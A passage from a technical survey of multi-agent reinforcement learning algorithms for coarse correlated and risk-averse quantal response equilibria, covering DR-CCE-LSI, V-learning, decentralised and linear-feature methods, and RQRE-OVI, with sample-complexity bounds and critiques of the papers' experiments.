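DR-CCE-LSI (distributionally robust CCE least square iteration) works backwards from step H before each episode, as OMNI-VI does. It knows the reward functions and has to estimate only the transitions. For each player i, it does the following:

1. For a cap α, it regresses the capped next-state values min(V(s′), α) on the feature vectors. The j-th coefficient estimates the average capped value under μⱼ.
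2. For each j, it picks the cap that maximises this coefficient minus σᵢα. The d distributions may need d different caps, so this takes d regressions per player.
3. It adds the reward and a bonus to the estimate, and cuts the result off at min(H, 1/σᵢ).

Find-CCE then rounds all n Q-functions together and returns a CCE of the rounded n-player stage game. With the same resolution as in OMNI-VI, rounding adds at most 4 to the bound on each player's regret over the whole run.

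The bonus for player i is

βᵢ Σ φⱼ(s, a) √(Λ⁻¹)ⱼⱼ,

where (Λ⁻¹)ⱼⱼ is the j-th diagonal entry of Λ⁻¹. Because the bonus uses only the diagonal, the rounded functions have nd + d parameters instead of nd + d². The factor βᵢ is therefore of order √(nd) · min(H, 1/σᵢ), apart from logarithms. For two players and 100 features, √(nd) is about 14, whereas NQOVI's β contains a factor of 100.

This bonus can stay large, however, because it measures how well the data identify each μⱼ separately, and some data never do. Suppose the players always choose an action with the feature vector (½, ½). They learn the average of μ₁ and μ₂ but cannot tell the two apart. After 9,998 visits, the ordinary bonus for this action would be 0.01β, but the new one is still about 0.71β. Zheng and Lin use this example to show that the sum of the bonuses can grow in proportion to K. An alternative action with features (1,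 0) would separate the two distributions, but it has the same bonus, which gives the players no extra reason to try it.

### The regret bound and its conditions

To rule out such cases, Zheng and Lin impose three conditions. The feature map must not squeeze a full-dimensional set of states and actions into fewer than d dimensions. The transitions must have a probability density, so that no single state has positive probability. Finally, there must be a constant c > 0 such that, for any d linearly independent feature vectors, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ φφᵀ is at least c. Every d visits then add at least c to the smallest eigenvalue of Λ, and all the bonuses shrink. The regret is of order

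dH · min(H, 1/min σᵢ) · √K.

This expression omits a factor of √n from βᵢ. Because of that factor, doubling the number of players doubles the number of episodes needed, even if d stays the same. Apart from that factor, the bound exceeds a lower bound for the single-player problem by a factor of √H.

The first and last conditions contradict each other whenever d is at least 2. A feature map that satisfies the first takes infinitely many values, some of which must lie arbitrarily close together. For example, the vectors (0.5, 0.5) and (0.51, 0.49) are linearly independent, but the smallest eigenvalue of Σ φφᵀ for this pair is about 0.0001. This eigenvalue tends to zero as the vectors approach each other, so no single c works for all such pairs. With a finite table of states, each feature vector has a single 1 and c = 1 works, but the transitions have no density and the players may keep returning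 to the same few states.

The regret bound in terms of the total bonus holds without these conditions. One could obtain the √K rate by directly assuming that every policy explores all d feature directions, as in the single-player papers that Zheng and Lin build on. NQOVI and OMNI-VI do not make this strong assumption, so the better dependence on d is not an improvement under the same assumptions.

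Zheng and Lin also conclude that players should have similar uncertainty levels, because the least cautious player determines the bound. With H = 100 and uncertainty levels of 0.5 and 0.02, the value ranges are 2 and 50, and the formula uses 50. But the least cautious player determines the bound only because the formula gives the largest regret of any player. The proof bounds each player's regret using that player's own βᵢ, so a cautious player keeps the better guarantee.

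### A test with five states

Zheng and Lin compare their algorithm with NQOVI in a game with two players, five states and three steps. In the starting state s₀, each player chooses action 0 or 1. If m players choose action 1, the game moves to s₁ or s₂ with probability 0.1m each, to the fail state with probability 0.1, and otherwise to a neutral state. Player 1 earns 1 per step in s₁, player 2 earns 1 per step in s₂, and each player earns 0.45 per step in the neutral state. During training, the game then stays in the state it reached. In the test, s₁ and s₂ instead lead to the fail state with probability ρ.

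If s₀ pays nothing, each player expects a total of 0.81 + m(0.02 − 0.1ρ):

| ρ | Both choose 0 | Both choose 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

A player who ignores the risk of failure should learn to choose 1, which is the worse choice once ρ exceeds 0.2. Zheng and Lin vary the neutral reward to make the game more or less sensitive to ρ. Averaging over 100 random seeds, they find that DR-CCE-LSI clearly outperforms NQOVI in sensitive games but does worse where changed transitions matter little.

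The definition of a robust CCE does not explain this result, though the result is plausible. If the same σ applies to all transitions, the worst-case model affects the neutral state as much as s₁ and s₂. Each player's robust value is then (1 − σ)(2 − σ)(0.405 + 0.01m), which is highest at m = 2 for every σ below 1. In the exact robust CCE, both players therefore choose 1, just as they do without robustness. The reported advantage must come from something else, such as applying the uncertainty only to s₁ and s₂, or errors remaining after a limited number of episodes.

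The game also does not test Find-CCE. The players always have the same expected total reward, and each player's choice affects both of them equally, so the equilibrium value does not jump when their preferred action changes. The transitions after s₀ also lack a density, so the game does not meet the conditions for the √K bound. This game alone cannot show how the algorithm would perform with many players, large state spaces or conflicting interests.

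### A robust equilibrium can still jump

Zheng and Lin motivate robustness partly by the sensitivity of equilibria to small changes in the environment. But robustness and stability are different properties, and neither implies the other. A robust CCE protects a finished plan against changes in the transitions, while stability means that a small change in payoffs changes the equilibrium value only slightly.

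At the last step of a game, no transitions remain, so a robust CCE is a CCE. If the players reach the giving game there, then whatever the uncertainty levels, its value still jumps by 1.01 when the small penalty becomes a bonus. If one transition leads to this game and σ = 0.1, the robust value before that transition jumps by 0.909.

A small change in the uncertainty level σ can also make the players' payoffs jump. Suppose each player can keep or give. Keeping earns the player 0.09 immediately. Giving adds 0.9 to the other player's reward and raises the chance of reaching a final state, worth 1 to both, by 0.1. In the worst case, that extra chance is worth 0.1(1 − σ) to the giver. If σ is 0.09, this is 0.091, so both players give and each expects 1.082. If σ is 0.11, it is 0.089, so both keep and each gets 0.09, almost a full unit less.

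The converse fails even with one player. Suppose the player can take 0.8 now or follow a path that leads to a reward of 1 in the simulator. The value of the best choice is Lipschitz in the payoffs. But if the path fails half the time in the real world, a player who chose it gets only 0.5 on average.

If each reward changes by at most δ, the robust value of a fixed policy changes by at most Hδ, because it is the lowest of the expected total rewards, each of which changes by at most Hδ. A robust CCE therefore remains a 2Hδ-approximate robust CCE, the same bound as for an ordinary CCE.

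### The cost of a joint table

NQOVI and DR-CCE-LSI both need a central solver with access to every player's Q-values. The stage-game table grows exponentially with the number of players, and the solver has to process these tables for many states before every episode.

The amount of data needed can grow just as quickly. NQOVI's bound depends only logarithmically on n if d is fixed, but d itself may depend on n. In a tabular game, d is the number of states times the number of joint actions, so adding a player with three actions triples d and multiplies the number of episodes in NQOVI's bound by 27. The bound for Multi-Nash-VI, an algorithm designed for tabular games, only triples, as Cisneros-Velarde and Koyejo acknowledge.

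Decentralised methods avoid the joint table. In *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026), for example, the number of episodes grows with the size of the largest action set of any one player. Extensions of these methods to linear features usually give each player a separate feature map, which is a different model from the linear Markov game.

Robustness adds further restrictions. Zheng and Lin point out that an earlier decentralised algorithm for robust games, which learns by playing, allows only very small uncertainty levels. The level can be at most the larger of η/(SH²) and p/H, where S is the number of states and p is the smallest positive transition probability. For η = 0.1, S = 100, H = 10 and p = 0.01, the limit is 0.001. Another algorithm avoids the exponential growth in data, but it needs a simulator that can start from any state. Zheng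 and Lin say that robust decentralised learning with linear features is an open problem. Their own algorithm appears to be the only one from 2025 or 2026 that uses Find-CCE.

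## Learning an equilibrium without solving a matrix game at each state

OMNI-VI, NQOVI and DR-CCE-LSI estimate a payoff table for each state and pass it to a solver, which must pick one equilibrium. Players need neither the table nor the solver if each runs a no-regret learning rule at every state. In a matrix game, the history of such play forms an approximate CCE, and V-learning extends this to Markov games. It returns a plan for replaying what the players did during training, so it never converts payoffs into an equilibrium.

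### One number per state

Yu Bai, Chi Jin and Tiancheng Yu introduced V-learning in 2020 for two-player zero-sum games. In October 2021, three groups independently extended it to general-sum games with any number of players. In the version from *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021), each player runs a separate copy of the algorithm and needs to see only the state and their own actions and rewards.

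Rewards lie between 0 and 1. For each step h and state s, a player stores a value estimate V(h, s), a count of visits and a mixed strategy. The estimate starts at H + 1 − h, the most the player could still earn, and the strategy starts out uniform. At each visit, the player does the following:

1. Draw an action from the strategy, and observe the reward r and the next state s′.
2. Raise the visit count to t and change the estimate to (1 − αₜ) V(h, s) + αₜ [r + V(h+1, s′) + βₜ].
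3. If the result exceeds H + 1 − h, use H + 1 − h as the estimate instead.
4. Pass the action and its loss, [H − r − V(h+1, s′)]/H, to a bandit algorithm, which adjusts the strategy for this state and step.

For a player with A actions, the bonus βₜ is of order √(H³A/t), up to logarithmic factors. It keeps the value estimates of rarely visited states high, which encourages the player to choose actions that lead to them.

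A bandit algorithm learns only from the payoff of the action it chose. V-learning needs one whose regret stays small for any sequence of losses, because the other players keep changing their behaviour. Such algorithms usually divide the observed loss by the probability of the chosen action and record a loss of zero for the others. An action with probability 0.1 and a loss of 0.5 gets an estimate of 5 when the player chooses it and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.5. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (Mao and Başar, 2021) adds a small number to the probability before dividing, to limit extreme estimates. Adding 0.025, for example, lowers the estimate of 5 to 4.

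The learning rate is αₜ = (H + 1)/(H + t), which gives more weight to recent visits because early visits relied on poor estimates of the next step. With H = 10 and 100 visits, the last seven visits carry just over half of the total weight. The weights also limit how much errors grow. The weights that a single visit receives across all later estimates add up to 1 + 1/H, so passing through H steps magnifies an error by at most (1 + 1/H)ᴴ, which is below 2.72. With equal weights of 1/t, this sum would grow logarithmically with the number of visits, and each step could magnify the error by that much.

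### Replaying the training history

After K episodes, the players use a shared random seed to carry out the final plan. They first draw one of the K episodes, k, uniformly. At each step, they draw one of the visits to the current state at the same step in episodes before k, weighting each visit as in the value estimate. Each player then uses the strategy they had at that visit, and the episode of that visit becomes k for the next step.

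Once the seed selects a visit, the players randomise independently. Their actions are still correlated overall because they all use strategies from that visit. They need to communicate only once, to agree on the seed.

Jin and colleagues emphasise that this saves memory when there are many players. The players store about HSK numbers for each action of each player, while a table of joint distributions needs HS numbers for each combination of actions. But with ten players and five actions each, this history takes less space than the table only if K is below about 195,000 episodes, and the guarantee needs far more. With twenty such players, the limit rises to about 950 billion.

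### Why a jump does not break the proof

The proof works backwards from the last step to show that, with high probability, V(h, s) is at least what the player could earn by deviating from the final plan.

V-learning estimates a state's value as a weighted average of the observed totals r + V(h+1, s′), plus bonuses. It uses each transition once, with the next-step value estimate from before that transition. The noise therefore has mean zero, and a standard bound applies without a cover. OMNI-VI needs a cover because it reuses old transitions with new value functions.

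The no-regret guarantee ensures that this average is at least what any fixed action would have earned against the others' past strategies, minus a small regret that the bonuses cover. The next-step estimates are also upper bounds, by induction. Each estimate refers to the later play that the seed pairs with that visit, so the bound applies to the plan the players actually carry out.

A matching lower estimate, used only in the proof, stays below the value of following the plan. The difference between the upper and lower estimates bounds the equilibrium gap. This argument does not compare the equilibria of two nearby payoff tables.

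If the other players suddenly stop giving and a player's payoff in some state drops from 1 to 0, the bandit algorithm's guarantee still holds because it covers any sequence of losses. The value estimate also changes gradually. With H = 10, one visit after the first 1,000 moves it only about 1% of the way to the new total. When the players replay the history, the seed pairs earlier actions with the later play that produced their value estimates.

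### How many episodes the players need

Let A now be the largest number of actions that any one player has. At each step, the bonuses add up to about √(H³SAK) over K episodes if the players visit all S states equally often, which is the worst case. Over H steps the total is √(H⁵SAK), so the average gap is about √(H⁵SA/K). It falls to η after about H⁵SA/η² episodes. The published bounds for an η-approximate CCE are as follows, without constants and logarithms:

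| Result | Date | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Nash-VI, with a central solver | Early 2021 | H⁴S² · (product of all action counts)/η² |
| Song and colleagues | October 2021 | H⁵SA/η² |
| Mao and Başar | October 2021 | H⁶SA/η² |
| Jin and colleagues | October 2021 | H⁵SA/η² |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | Follows from earlier single-player results | H³SA/η² |

All of these results remain valid, but the H⁵ bound supersedes the H⁶ one. Mao and Başar need the extra factor of H because the regret bound for their bandit algorithm is larger by √H, which makes the bonus larger. They derive the lower bound from games in which only one player has a choice, because any algorithm that learns a CCE must be able to solve these single-player problems.

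V-learning's dependence on S, A and η is therefore optimal up to logarithmic factors, but its bound still exceeds the lower bound by a factor of H². Jin and colleagues attribute one factor of H to the learning rate and suggest that a sharper regret bound might remove the other. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* still used H⁵ as the benchmark in 2026.

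With ten players who have five actions each, the centralised bound contains a factor of 5^10, or almost ten million, while the corresponding factor in V-learning's bound is 5. The centralised method can still need less data in small games with many steps. For two players with A actions each, its bound is lower when SA < H, where S is the number of states and H is the number of steps.

V-learning's bound is modest by comparison but still large. For H = 10, S = 100, A = 5 and η = 0.1, it is five billion episodes, and even the lower bound is 50 million.

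No algorithm can do as well for Nash equilibria. Song and colleagues note that learning an approximate Nash equilibrium can require exponentially many samples in the number of players, even in a one-step game where each player has two actions. But V-learning finds a correlated equilibrium in about H⁵SA²/η² episodes if the bandit algorithm also limits the gain from replacing each action with another.

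### The price of a policy without memory

V-learning's output policy is not Markov, because the training visit sampled at one step affects which strategies the players use later. Averaging the training strategies in each state would give a Markov policy, but that policy may not be an equilibrium.

Suppose player 1 can stop, which pays each player 0.5, or enter a giving game in which giving is free. During the first half of training, both players keep, so player 1 learns to stop and enters only occasionally. During the second half, both give and player 1 enters. The replayed plan stops half the time and otherwise enters and gives, for an average of about 0.75. Player 1 cannot improve on this, because if it always entered, player 2 would give only half the time.

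If we average the strategies over all visits, player 1 still enters half the time. But almost all visits to the giving game come from the second half of training, so giving has probability close to 1 under the averaged strategies. Player 1 could therefore gain nearly 0.25 by always entering.

In two-player zero-sum games, Jin and colleagues obtain Markov policies without extra episodes by never letting the value estimates rise. Their method relies on all equilibria having the same value, but equilibria in general-sum games can have different values.

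Daskalakis and colleagues gave the first algorithm that learns a Markov CCE of a general-sum game from an amount of data polynomial in every parameter, including the number of players. In each stage of the algorithm, the players learn a policy for the last step first and keep it fixed while they learn the step before it, so the value target stays the same. The policy depends on the time step because stationary CCEs are PPAD-hard to compute.

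The amount of data grows as 1/η³, so halving η takes eight times as much data, instead of the four times it would take at a rate of 1/η². Daskalakis and colleagues suspect that their exploration bonuses, which treat poorly explored states as if they gave the maximum payoff, are too crude to achieve a better rate. They also point out that no algorithm can learn a perfect nonstationary CCE in this setting, because it would have to hold even from states that the players never reach.

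Later work restored the 1/η² rate. *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (Dai, Cui and Du, 2024) gives H⁶S²A/η² as the best bound for Markov policies in games with few states. This is HS times V-learning's bound, or 1,000 times when H = 10 and S = 100.

### A separate feature map for each player

V-learning stores an estimate for every state, so it cannot handle very large state spaces. A linear Markov game replaces the states with features, but these describe joint actions, and the number of features may grow exponentially with the number of players.

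In 2023, Cui, Zhang and Du, and separately Wang and colleagues, proposed independent features instead, where each player i has a feature vector φᵢ(s, aᵢ) that depends only on the state and their own action. Whenever the other players follow a fixed policy, player i's expected reward and next-state probabilities must be linear in φᵢ. If the states and actions are finite, φᵢ needs only one entry for each pair of a state and one of player i's actions, however many other players there are.

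The weights in this linear model depend on the other players' policies, so they change as those players learn. Cui and colleagues keep each policy fixed for many episodes, which makes the environment nearly stationary. Their bound on the data needed is d⁴H¹⁰n⁴/η⁴ for n players, so halving η multiplies the bound by 16.

Wang and colleagues repeatedly relearn the policy from the last step back to the first, keeping the later steps fixed. After t rounds, the policy is a CCE up to an error of about 1/√t. The method needs a non-random upper bound on the gap of each new policy. To get one, the players explore their actions uniformly, which leads to a bound of d⁴H⁶n²A⁵/η². With ten players, ten steps and η = 0.1, this is lower than the bound of Cui and colleagues if each player has at most about 40 actions.

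Dai and colleagues keep the backward scheme but allow the bound on the gap to be random. The bound only has to exceed the true gap with high probability and be small on average. Some estimation errors are small on average but occasionally huge, so the algorithm covers them with bonuses that vary by action. The result combines the 1/η² rate with only a logarithmic dependence on A. Their bound also contains the logarithm of the number of states, which is manageable for a finite game like Go, where they count 3³⁶¹ board states and the natural logarithm is about 397.

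None of these methods picks an equilibrium from an estimated payoff table, but the linear assumption is harder to satisfy when the other players' policies vary sharply between states. In the giving game with states between 0 and 1, if player 2 gives in every state below w and keeps in every state above it, player 1's expected reward drops by 1 at w. If w can be any number between 0 and 1, no finite feature vector that depends only on the state and player 1's action can represent all these drops. A feature vector for joint actions avoids this problem because it can include whether player 2 gives.

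### Faster learning when the game is known

When the game is known, players don't have to explore, and the question is how many rounds of simulated play they need. Ordinary no-regret rules reduce the gap to about 1/√T after T rounds. They protect against opponents who change their behaviour arbitrarily, but opponents who use the same gradual rule are more predictable.

Follow-the-regularised-leader is a no-regret rule that picks the mixed strategy that maximises total past payoff plus a bonus for randomness. With entropy as the bonus, it becomes smooth fictitious play, in which the probability of each action is proportional to e^(λU), where U is the action's total past payoff and λ is a learning rate. The optimistic version counts the latest payoff twice, using the second count as a forecast of the next payoff. Suppose action A's total is 2 above action B's, A earned 0.5 more than B in the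 last round, and λ = 0.1. The ordinary rule then plays A with probability 0.550, and the optimistic rule plays it with probability 0.562.

The forecast is accurate when payoffs change slowly. Apart from constants and logarithms, a player's total regret is at most

1/λ + λ · (sum of squared payoff changes) − (1/λ) · (sum of squared changes in the player's own strategy).

In a matrix game, a player's payoffs change only because the other players change their strategies. If λ is small, the negative terms cancel the positive ones when we add up all players' regret bounds, so the total regret no longer grows like √T. In a Markov game, the value estimates for the next step also change the payoffs, but the learning rate αₜ keeps these changes small.

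The equilibrium gap depends on the largest regret, so a small total does not guarantee a small gap. For example, regrets of 10 and −9 add up to only 1, but the largest is 10. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (Yorulmaz and Basar, 2025) solves this by bounding a modified regret that is never negative. Its rule slows down learning when a player is already doing much better than any fixed action would have done. Yorulmaz and Basar adapted the rule from a method for matrix games that Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina published earlier in 2025.

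The gap then shrinks like log T/T, compared with (log T)⁵/T in the best earlier result, from 2024. These rates differ by a factor of (log T)⁴, which is about 184,000 at a billion rounds. The new bound still has large constants, so for two players with two actions each and two steps, it guarantees a gap below 0.1 only after about 140 million rounds. The earlier guarantee does not apply until about three billion rounds.

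Yorulmaz and Basar tested the algorithm on nine randomly generated two-state games of this size and report that the gap fell at the predicted rate. In all nine, the state stays the same with probability 0.8 whatever the players do, so the test provides little evidence about games in which the players' actions affect the next state.

Backward induction would solve such small games directly. Learning is more useful when there are many players and the joint table is too large. However, the algorithm assumes that an oracle gives each player the expected reward and next-state probabilities for each of their actions, averaged over the others' strategies. Computing these averages exactly can require summing over all combinations of actions, unless the game has a simpler structure.

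### Games in which only a total matters

In an aggregative game, each player's reward depends on the state, their own action and a summary of the others' actions, such as total demand in a market. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* presents a version of V-learning for such games. The algorithm divides the visits to each state into stages. It updates the value estimate only at the end of a stage, so the next-step targets change only occasionally, and then resets the strategy to uniform. The more the observed summary fluctuates within a stage, the longer the next stage becomes.

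The paper's bound is H⁵SA/η² episodes, the same as for general games, so it does not show that the aggregative structure reduces the data needed. The rule for the stage length also has a flaw. The first stage lasts H visits, and the rule multiplies this by 1 + 1/H and by a coefficient of at most 1, then rounds down. Unless the coefficient is exactly 1, the next stage again lasts H visits. If the stages stay at this length, every estimate uses only H samples and its error never shrinks, so the guarantee needs a further condition that makes the stages grow.

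The experiment uses a fishing game with two players and two steps. Each player sets out either three or five nets, and more nets in total make low fish stocks more likely at the next step. Each player's total reward settled at about 19.2 to 19.5, more than with independent Q-learning, in which each player ignores the other. But the paper plots rewards instead of the equilibrium gap. Players can earn high rewards from a plan even if one of them would gain by deviating from it, as when both players give although giving lowers the giver's own reward. The experiment is therefore evidence that the algorithm earns high rewards, but it does not test whether the algorithm finds a CCE.

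### Different runs, different equilibria

Unlike a matrix-game solver, V-learning has no step at which to apply a rule for choosing among equilibria, and the players do not see each other's rewards. Different equilibria may have different values, so Mao and Başar measure regret against the value of the policy the players learned.

In Chicken, one run may therefore end with the row driver daring, for payoffs of (7, 2), and another with the column driver daring, for payoffs of (2, 7). Both outcomes satisfy the guarantee. Each run's value estimates apply only to its own plan and can't be used to predict the result of another run.

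Even when the equilibrium is unique, separate learning runs can end with different values at realistic accuracies. In the giving game with a cost of 0.01, every plan is a 0.01-approximate CCE. A bandit algorithm guarantees this accuracy after about 20,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, but at that point the players may still be giving in one run and keeping in another. Guaranteeing that each player gives at most 1% of the time requires an approximation error below 0.0001, which takes about 200 million rounds. If giving costs only 0.001, the same guarantee takes about 20 billion rounds.

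## Equilibrium concepts that vary smoothly with payoffs

Find-CCE rounds the payoffs before solving a stage game, and V-learning doesn't solve stage games at all. A third approach still solves stage games but replaces the CCE with an equilibrium that is unique and changes gradually with the payoffs. Researchers usually get such an equilibrium by assuming that players make mistakes and dislike risk.

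### Players who make mistakes

In 1995 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed the quantal response equilibrium (QRE), in which players randomise independently and choose better actions more often, but not always. In the most common version, the logit QRE, a player chooses each action with a probability proportional to

e^(λ · expected payoff of the action),

given the other players' strategies. The precision λ measures how reliably players pick the better action. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and as λ grows they approach a best reply. Equivalently, each player maximises their expected payoff plus 1/λ times the entropy of their own strategy.

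In the giving game, giving costs the giver c whatever the other player does, so each player gives with probability 1/(1 + e^(λc)):

| Precision λ | Probability of giving, cost 0.01 | Probability of giving, bonus 0.01 | Value, cost 0.01 | Value, bonus 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.498 | 0.502 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.475 | 0.525 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | 0.00004 | 1.01 |

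At a precision of λ = 10, the value moves by 0.06 instead of jumping by 1.01. Near c = 0, the value changes λ/4 + 1/2 times as fast as the cost c, so it becomes more sensitive as λ grows, and the jump returns as λ goes to infinity.

A QRE is also an approximate equilibrium. With m actions, entropy is at most log m, so a player gives up at most (log m)/λ in expected payoff by randomizing. For two actions and a precision λ of 10, this bound is 0.07.

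However, a game can have several QREs. Suppose two players each choose A or B and earn 1 if they match. If λ is above 2, there are three QREs. At λ = 10, both players choose A with probability 0.99995 in one QRE and B with the same probability in another, so a selection rule can still jump between them. Multiplying the payoffs by 10 lowers the threshold for λ to 0.2, so no fixed precision guarantees a unique QRE in every game.

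### Adding an imagined adversary

Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, removed this dependence on the payoffs by also making players risk-averse. Each player i imagines an adversary who can replace the opponents' strategy π₋ᵢ with a worse one, p, but pays a penalty D for moving away from π₋ᵢ. Player i then chooses the mixed strategy πᵢ that maximises

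min {Σ πᵢ(aᵢ) p(a₋ᵢ) uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + D(p, π₋ᵢ)/τᵢ} − ν(πᵢ)/λᵢ,

where the minimum runs over p. The function ν is smaller for more random strategies, and if it is negative entropy, the last term is the one from the logit QRE. A larger τᵢ makes the adversary's penalty cheaper and the player more cautious. A risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE) is a set of strategies, one per player, that all maximise this objective given the others.

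A common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. Suppose a player can hunt stag, which is worth 4 if the partner also hunts stag and 0 otherwise, or hare, which is always worth 2. If the partner is equally likely to hunt either, both actions have an expected payoff of 2. With τ = 1, however, the adversary lowers the probability that the partner hunts stag from 0.5 to 0.018. The risk-adjusted payoff of stag, including the penalty, is then 0.675, while that of hare remains 2.

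Players in this model are averse only to the randomness of others. If they also disliked their own, an equilibrium might not exist.

To compute an RQE, Mazumdar and colleagues turn the n imagined adversaries into real players. In the resulting 2n-player game, each adversary tries to lower its own player's payoff, and the payoffs uᵢ cancel within each pair, as in a zero-sum game. If the noise and risk aversion are strong enough, the original players' individual strategies in any CCE of the enlarged game form an RQE of the original game. No-regret learning can therefore find an RQE quickly. The condition on noise and risk aversion involves only λ, τ and the functions D and ν, so the same condition applies to every payoff table.

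Mazumdar and colleagues also report that parameters within this tractable range reproduce people's average play in 13 laboratory games to within 1%. The range therefore allows realistic behaviour, but this is weak evidence that the model predicts play, because the researchers could choose up to four parameters per game to match the average strategies of two players.

### The Lipschitz bound and its proof

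In 2025 Zhang and Mazumdar proved that the RQE of a two-player game is unique and Lipschitz if the enlarged four-player game is α-strongly monotone. Let z list the strategies of all four players, and let F(z) list the gradient of each one's cost with respect to their own strategy. The condition is that for any z and z′,

(z − z′)·(F(z) − F(z′)) ≥ α‖z − z′‖².

If two payoff tables differ by at most δ in every entry, the distance between their RQEs is then at most

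2(√|A₁| + √|A₂|) δ/α,

where |A₁| and |A₂| are the players' numbers of actions. With two actions each, this is about 5.7δ/α.

The proof compares the equilibrium z of one payoff table with the equilibrium z′ of the other. Under the first table, no player can lower their cost by moving from z towards z′, and under the second, none can by moving from z′ towards z. Adding these two conditions gives (z − z′)·(F(z) − F′(z′)) ≤ 0, where F′ is the gradient for the second table. The change in payoffs can lower this product by at most 2(√|A₁| + √|A₂|) δ‖z − z′‖, because the gradient's noise and risk terms do not depend on the payoffs. The change in strategies adds at least α‖z − z′‖². Since the product is at most zero, ‖z − z′‖ is at most 2(√|A₁| + √|A₂|) δ/α.

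The constant α cannot exceed the curvature of the noise term, which is proportional to 1/λ. The bound therefore grows at least in proportion to the precision λ, as the sensitivity does in the giving game.

For KL penalties with the log barrier ν(πᵢ) = −Σ log πᵢ(aᵢ), the condition of Mazumdar and colleagues guarantees a unique RQE when λ₁λ₂ ≤ τ₁τ₂. The 2025 condition requires both λ₁ < 4τ₂ and λ₂ < 4τ₁. *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2026) weights the players differently in the definition of monotonicity and needs only λ₁λ₂ < 16τ₁τ₂. If τ₁ = τ₂ = 1, the precisions λ₁ = 10 and λ₂ = 1 meet only this last condition. The same condition guarantees uniqueness for entropy combined with the reverse KL divergence, which swaps the two distributions.

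### From a Lipschitz bound to a contraction

The 2025 paper also replaces the equilibrium value in value iteration with the RQE value and states that each update is then a contraction if the discount factor satisfies

γ < α/(α + 2L(√|A₁| + √|A₂|)),

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the penalty D. With two actions each and L = 1, an α of 1 allows only discount factors below 0.15, and γ = 0.9 would require an α of about 51. The resulting Q-learning rule needs to know the transition probabilities and to solve for an RQE at every state.

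However, the theorem's conditions conflict. The penalty must be a metric, so moving the adversary's strategy in two steps cannot incur a smaller total penalty than moving it in one. But strong monotonicity requires a strongly convex penalty, for which moving half the distance incurs less than half the penalty. Two half-steps would then incur a smaller total penalty than the whole step, so no metric can be strongly convex.

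The 2026 paper shows that with KL penalties, log barriers and bounded Q-values, the update is a contraction if the discount factor is below some threshold. This makes it possible to learn a stationary equilibrium of a general-sum discounted game, even though stationary CCEs are PPAD-hard to compute. The hardness result does not rule this out because the learned equilibrium is an RQE, which need not be a CCE.

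### Learning strategies faster than values

The 2026 algorithm is an actor-critic method, in which the actor updates the strategies and the critic updates the Q-values. Most such methods update the critic faster, but here the actor takes larger steps, so the strategies stay close to the RQE of the current stage games as the Q-values slowly change. The algorithm never has to solve a stage game completely.

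If the transitions are known, the strategies converge to the RQE at a geometric rate. If the algorithm learns from samples with constant step sizes, the expected squared distance to the RQE shrinks geometrically to a floor proportional to the critic's step size. Shrinking the step sizes over time removes the floor. Besides strong monotonicity and the contraction, the guarantee requires that every policy keeps visiting every state and that the sampling policy keeps each action's probability above some minimum. The algorithm also needs access to the opponents' policies.

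Zhang and Mazumdar tested the method in three settings, including a one-shot inspection game and a grid world. In the inspection game, gradient descent failed to converge when players were risk-neutral, and converged faster when they were more risk-averse. They set 1/λ to 0.2, for which the uniqueness condition requires τ above 1.25 if both players are alike. In the grid world, two agents could cooperate for a medium reward or defect for a high reward that they got only if the other cooperated, much like in Chicken. Rewards were much more consistent across ten risk-averse training runs than across ten risk-neutral ones, some of which may never have converged.

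In the third setting, two agents chased a third whose policy was fixed. Over five runs, the risk-averse method earned 36.7 on average (standard deviation 2.7). The standard methods MAPPO and MADDPG earned 35.5 (4.9) and 30.2 (9.5). The lead over MAPPO is too small to mean much with five runs. Both pursuers received a reward whenever either caught the target, so this game was also close to common-interest. Zhang and Mazumdar acknowledge that some experiments used parameters outside the conditions of the theorems. Those experiments suggest that mild risk aversion helps in practice, but they do not test the guarantee.

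### RQRE-OVI

Jake Gonzales and colleagues apply the same idea to linear Markov games in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. Their algorithm, RQRE-OVI, resembles NQOVI but solves each stage game for an RQE instead of a Nash equilibrium. Players can also be averse to random transitions.

The proof for RQRE-OVI, like the one for NQOVI, needs a cover of the value functions. If the RQE is Lipschitz in the Q-values, a fine enough cover of the Q-functions provides one, and Find-CCE's rounding becomes unnecessary. The Lipschitz constant has little effect on the logarithm of the cover's size. In the earlier example with d = 10, a constant of 1,000 requires a resolution 1,000 times finer, but this raises the logarithm only from about 4,600 to about 6,000. A contraction argument, by contrast, would fail for nearly every discount factor with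 a constant that large.

Over K episodes, the total regret is at most of order

M · B · √(d³H³K) + KH · (approximation errors), with B = H(1 + (log m)/λ).

M measures how strongly the risk adjustment for transitions magnifies errors, and is at most 1 for many common risk measures. The approximation errors come from estimating the two kinds of risk and from solving the stage games inexactly. If M = 1 and the precision is high, the first term is of order √(d³H⁵K), the same as for NQOVI. The second term is proportional to K, so the bound on the average regret cannot fall below H times the approximation errors. Regret here is the gain in risk-adjusted payoff from deviating, so low regret means the policy is close to an RQE, not to a Nash equilibrium. Higher precision improves the bound through B, even though it makes the equilibrium more sensitive.

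### Two claims about stability

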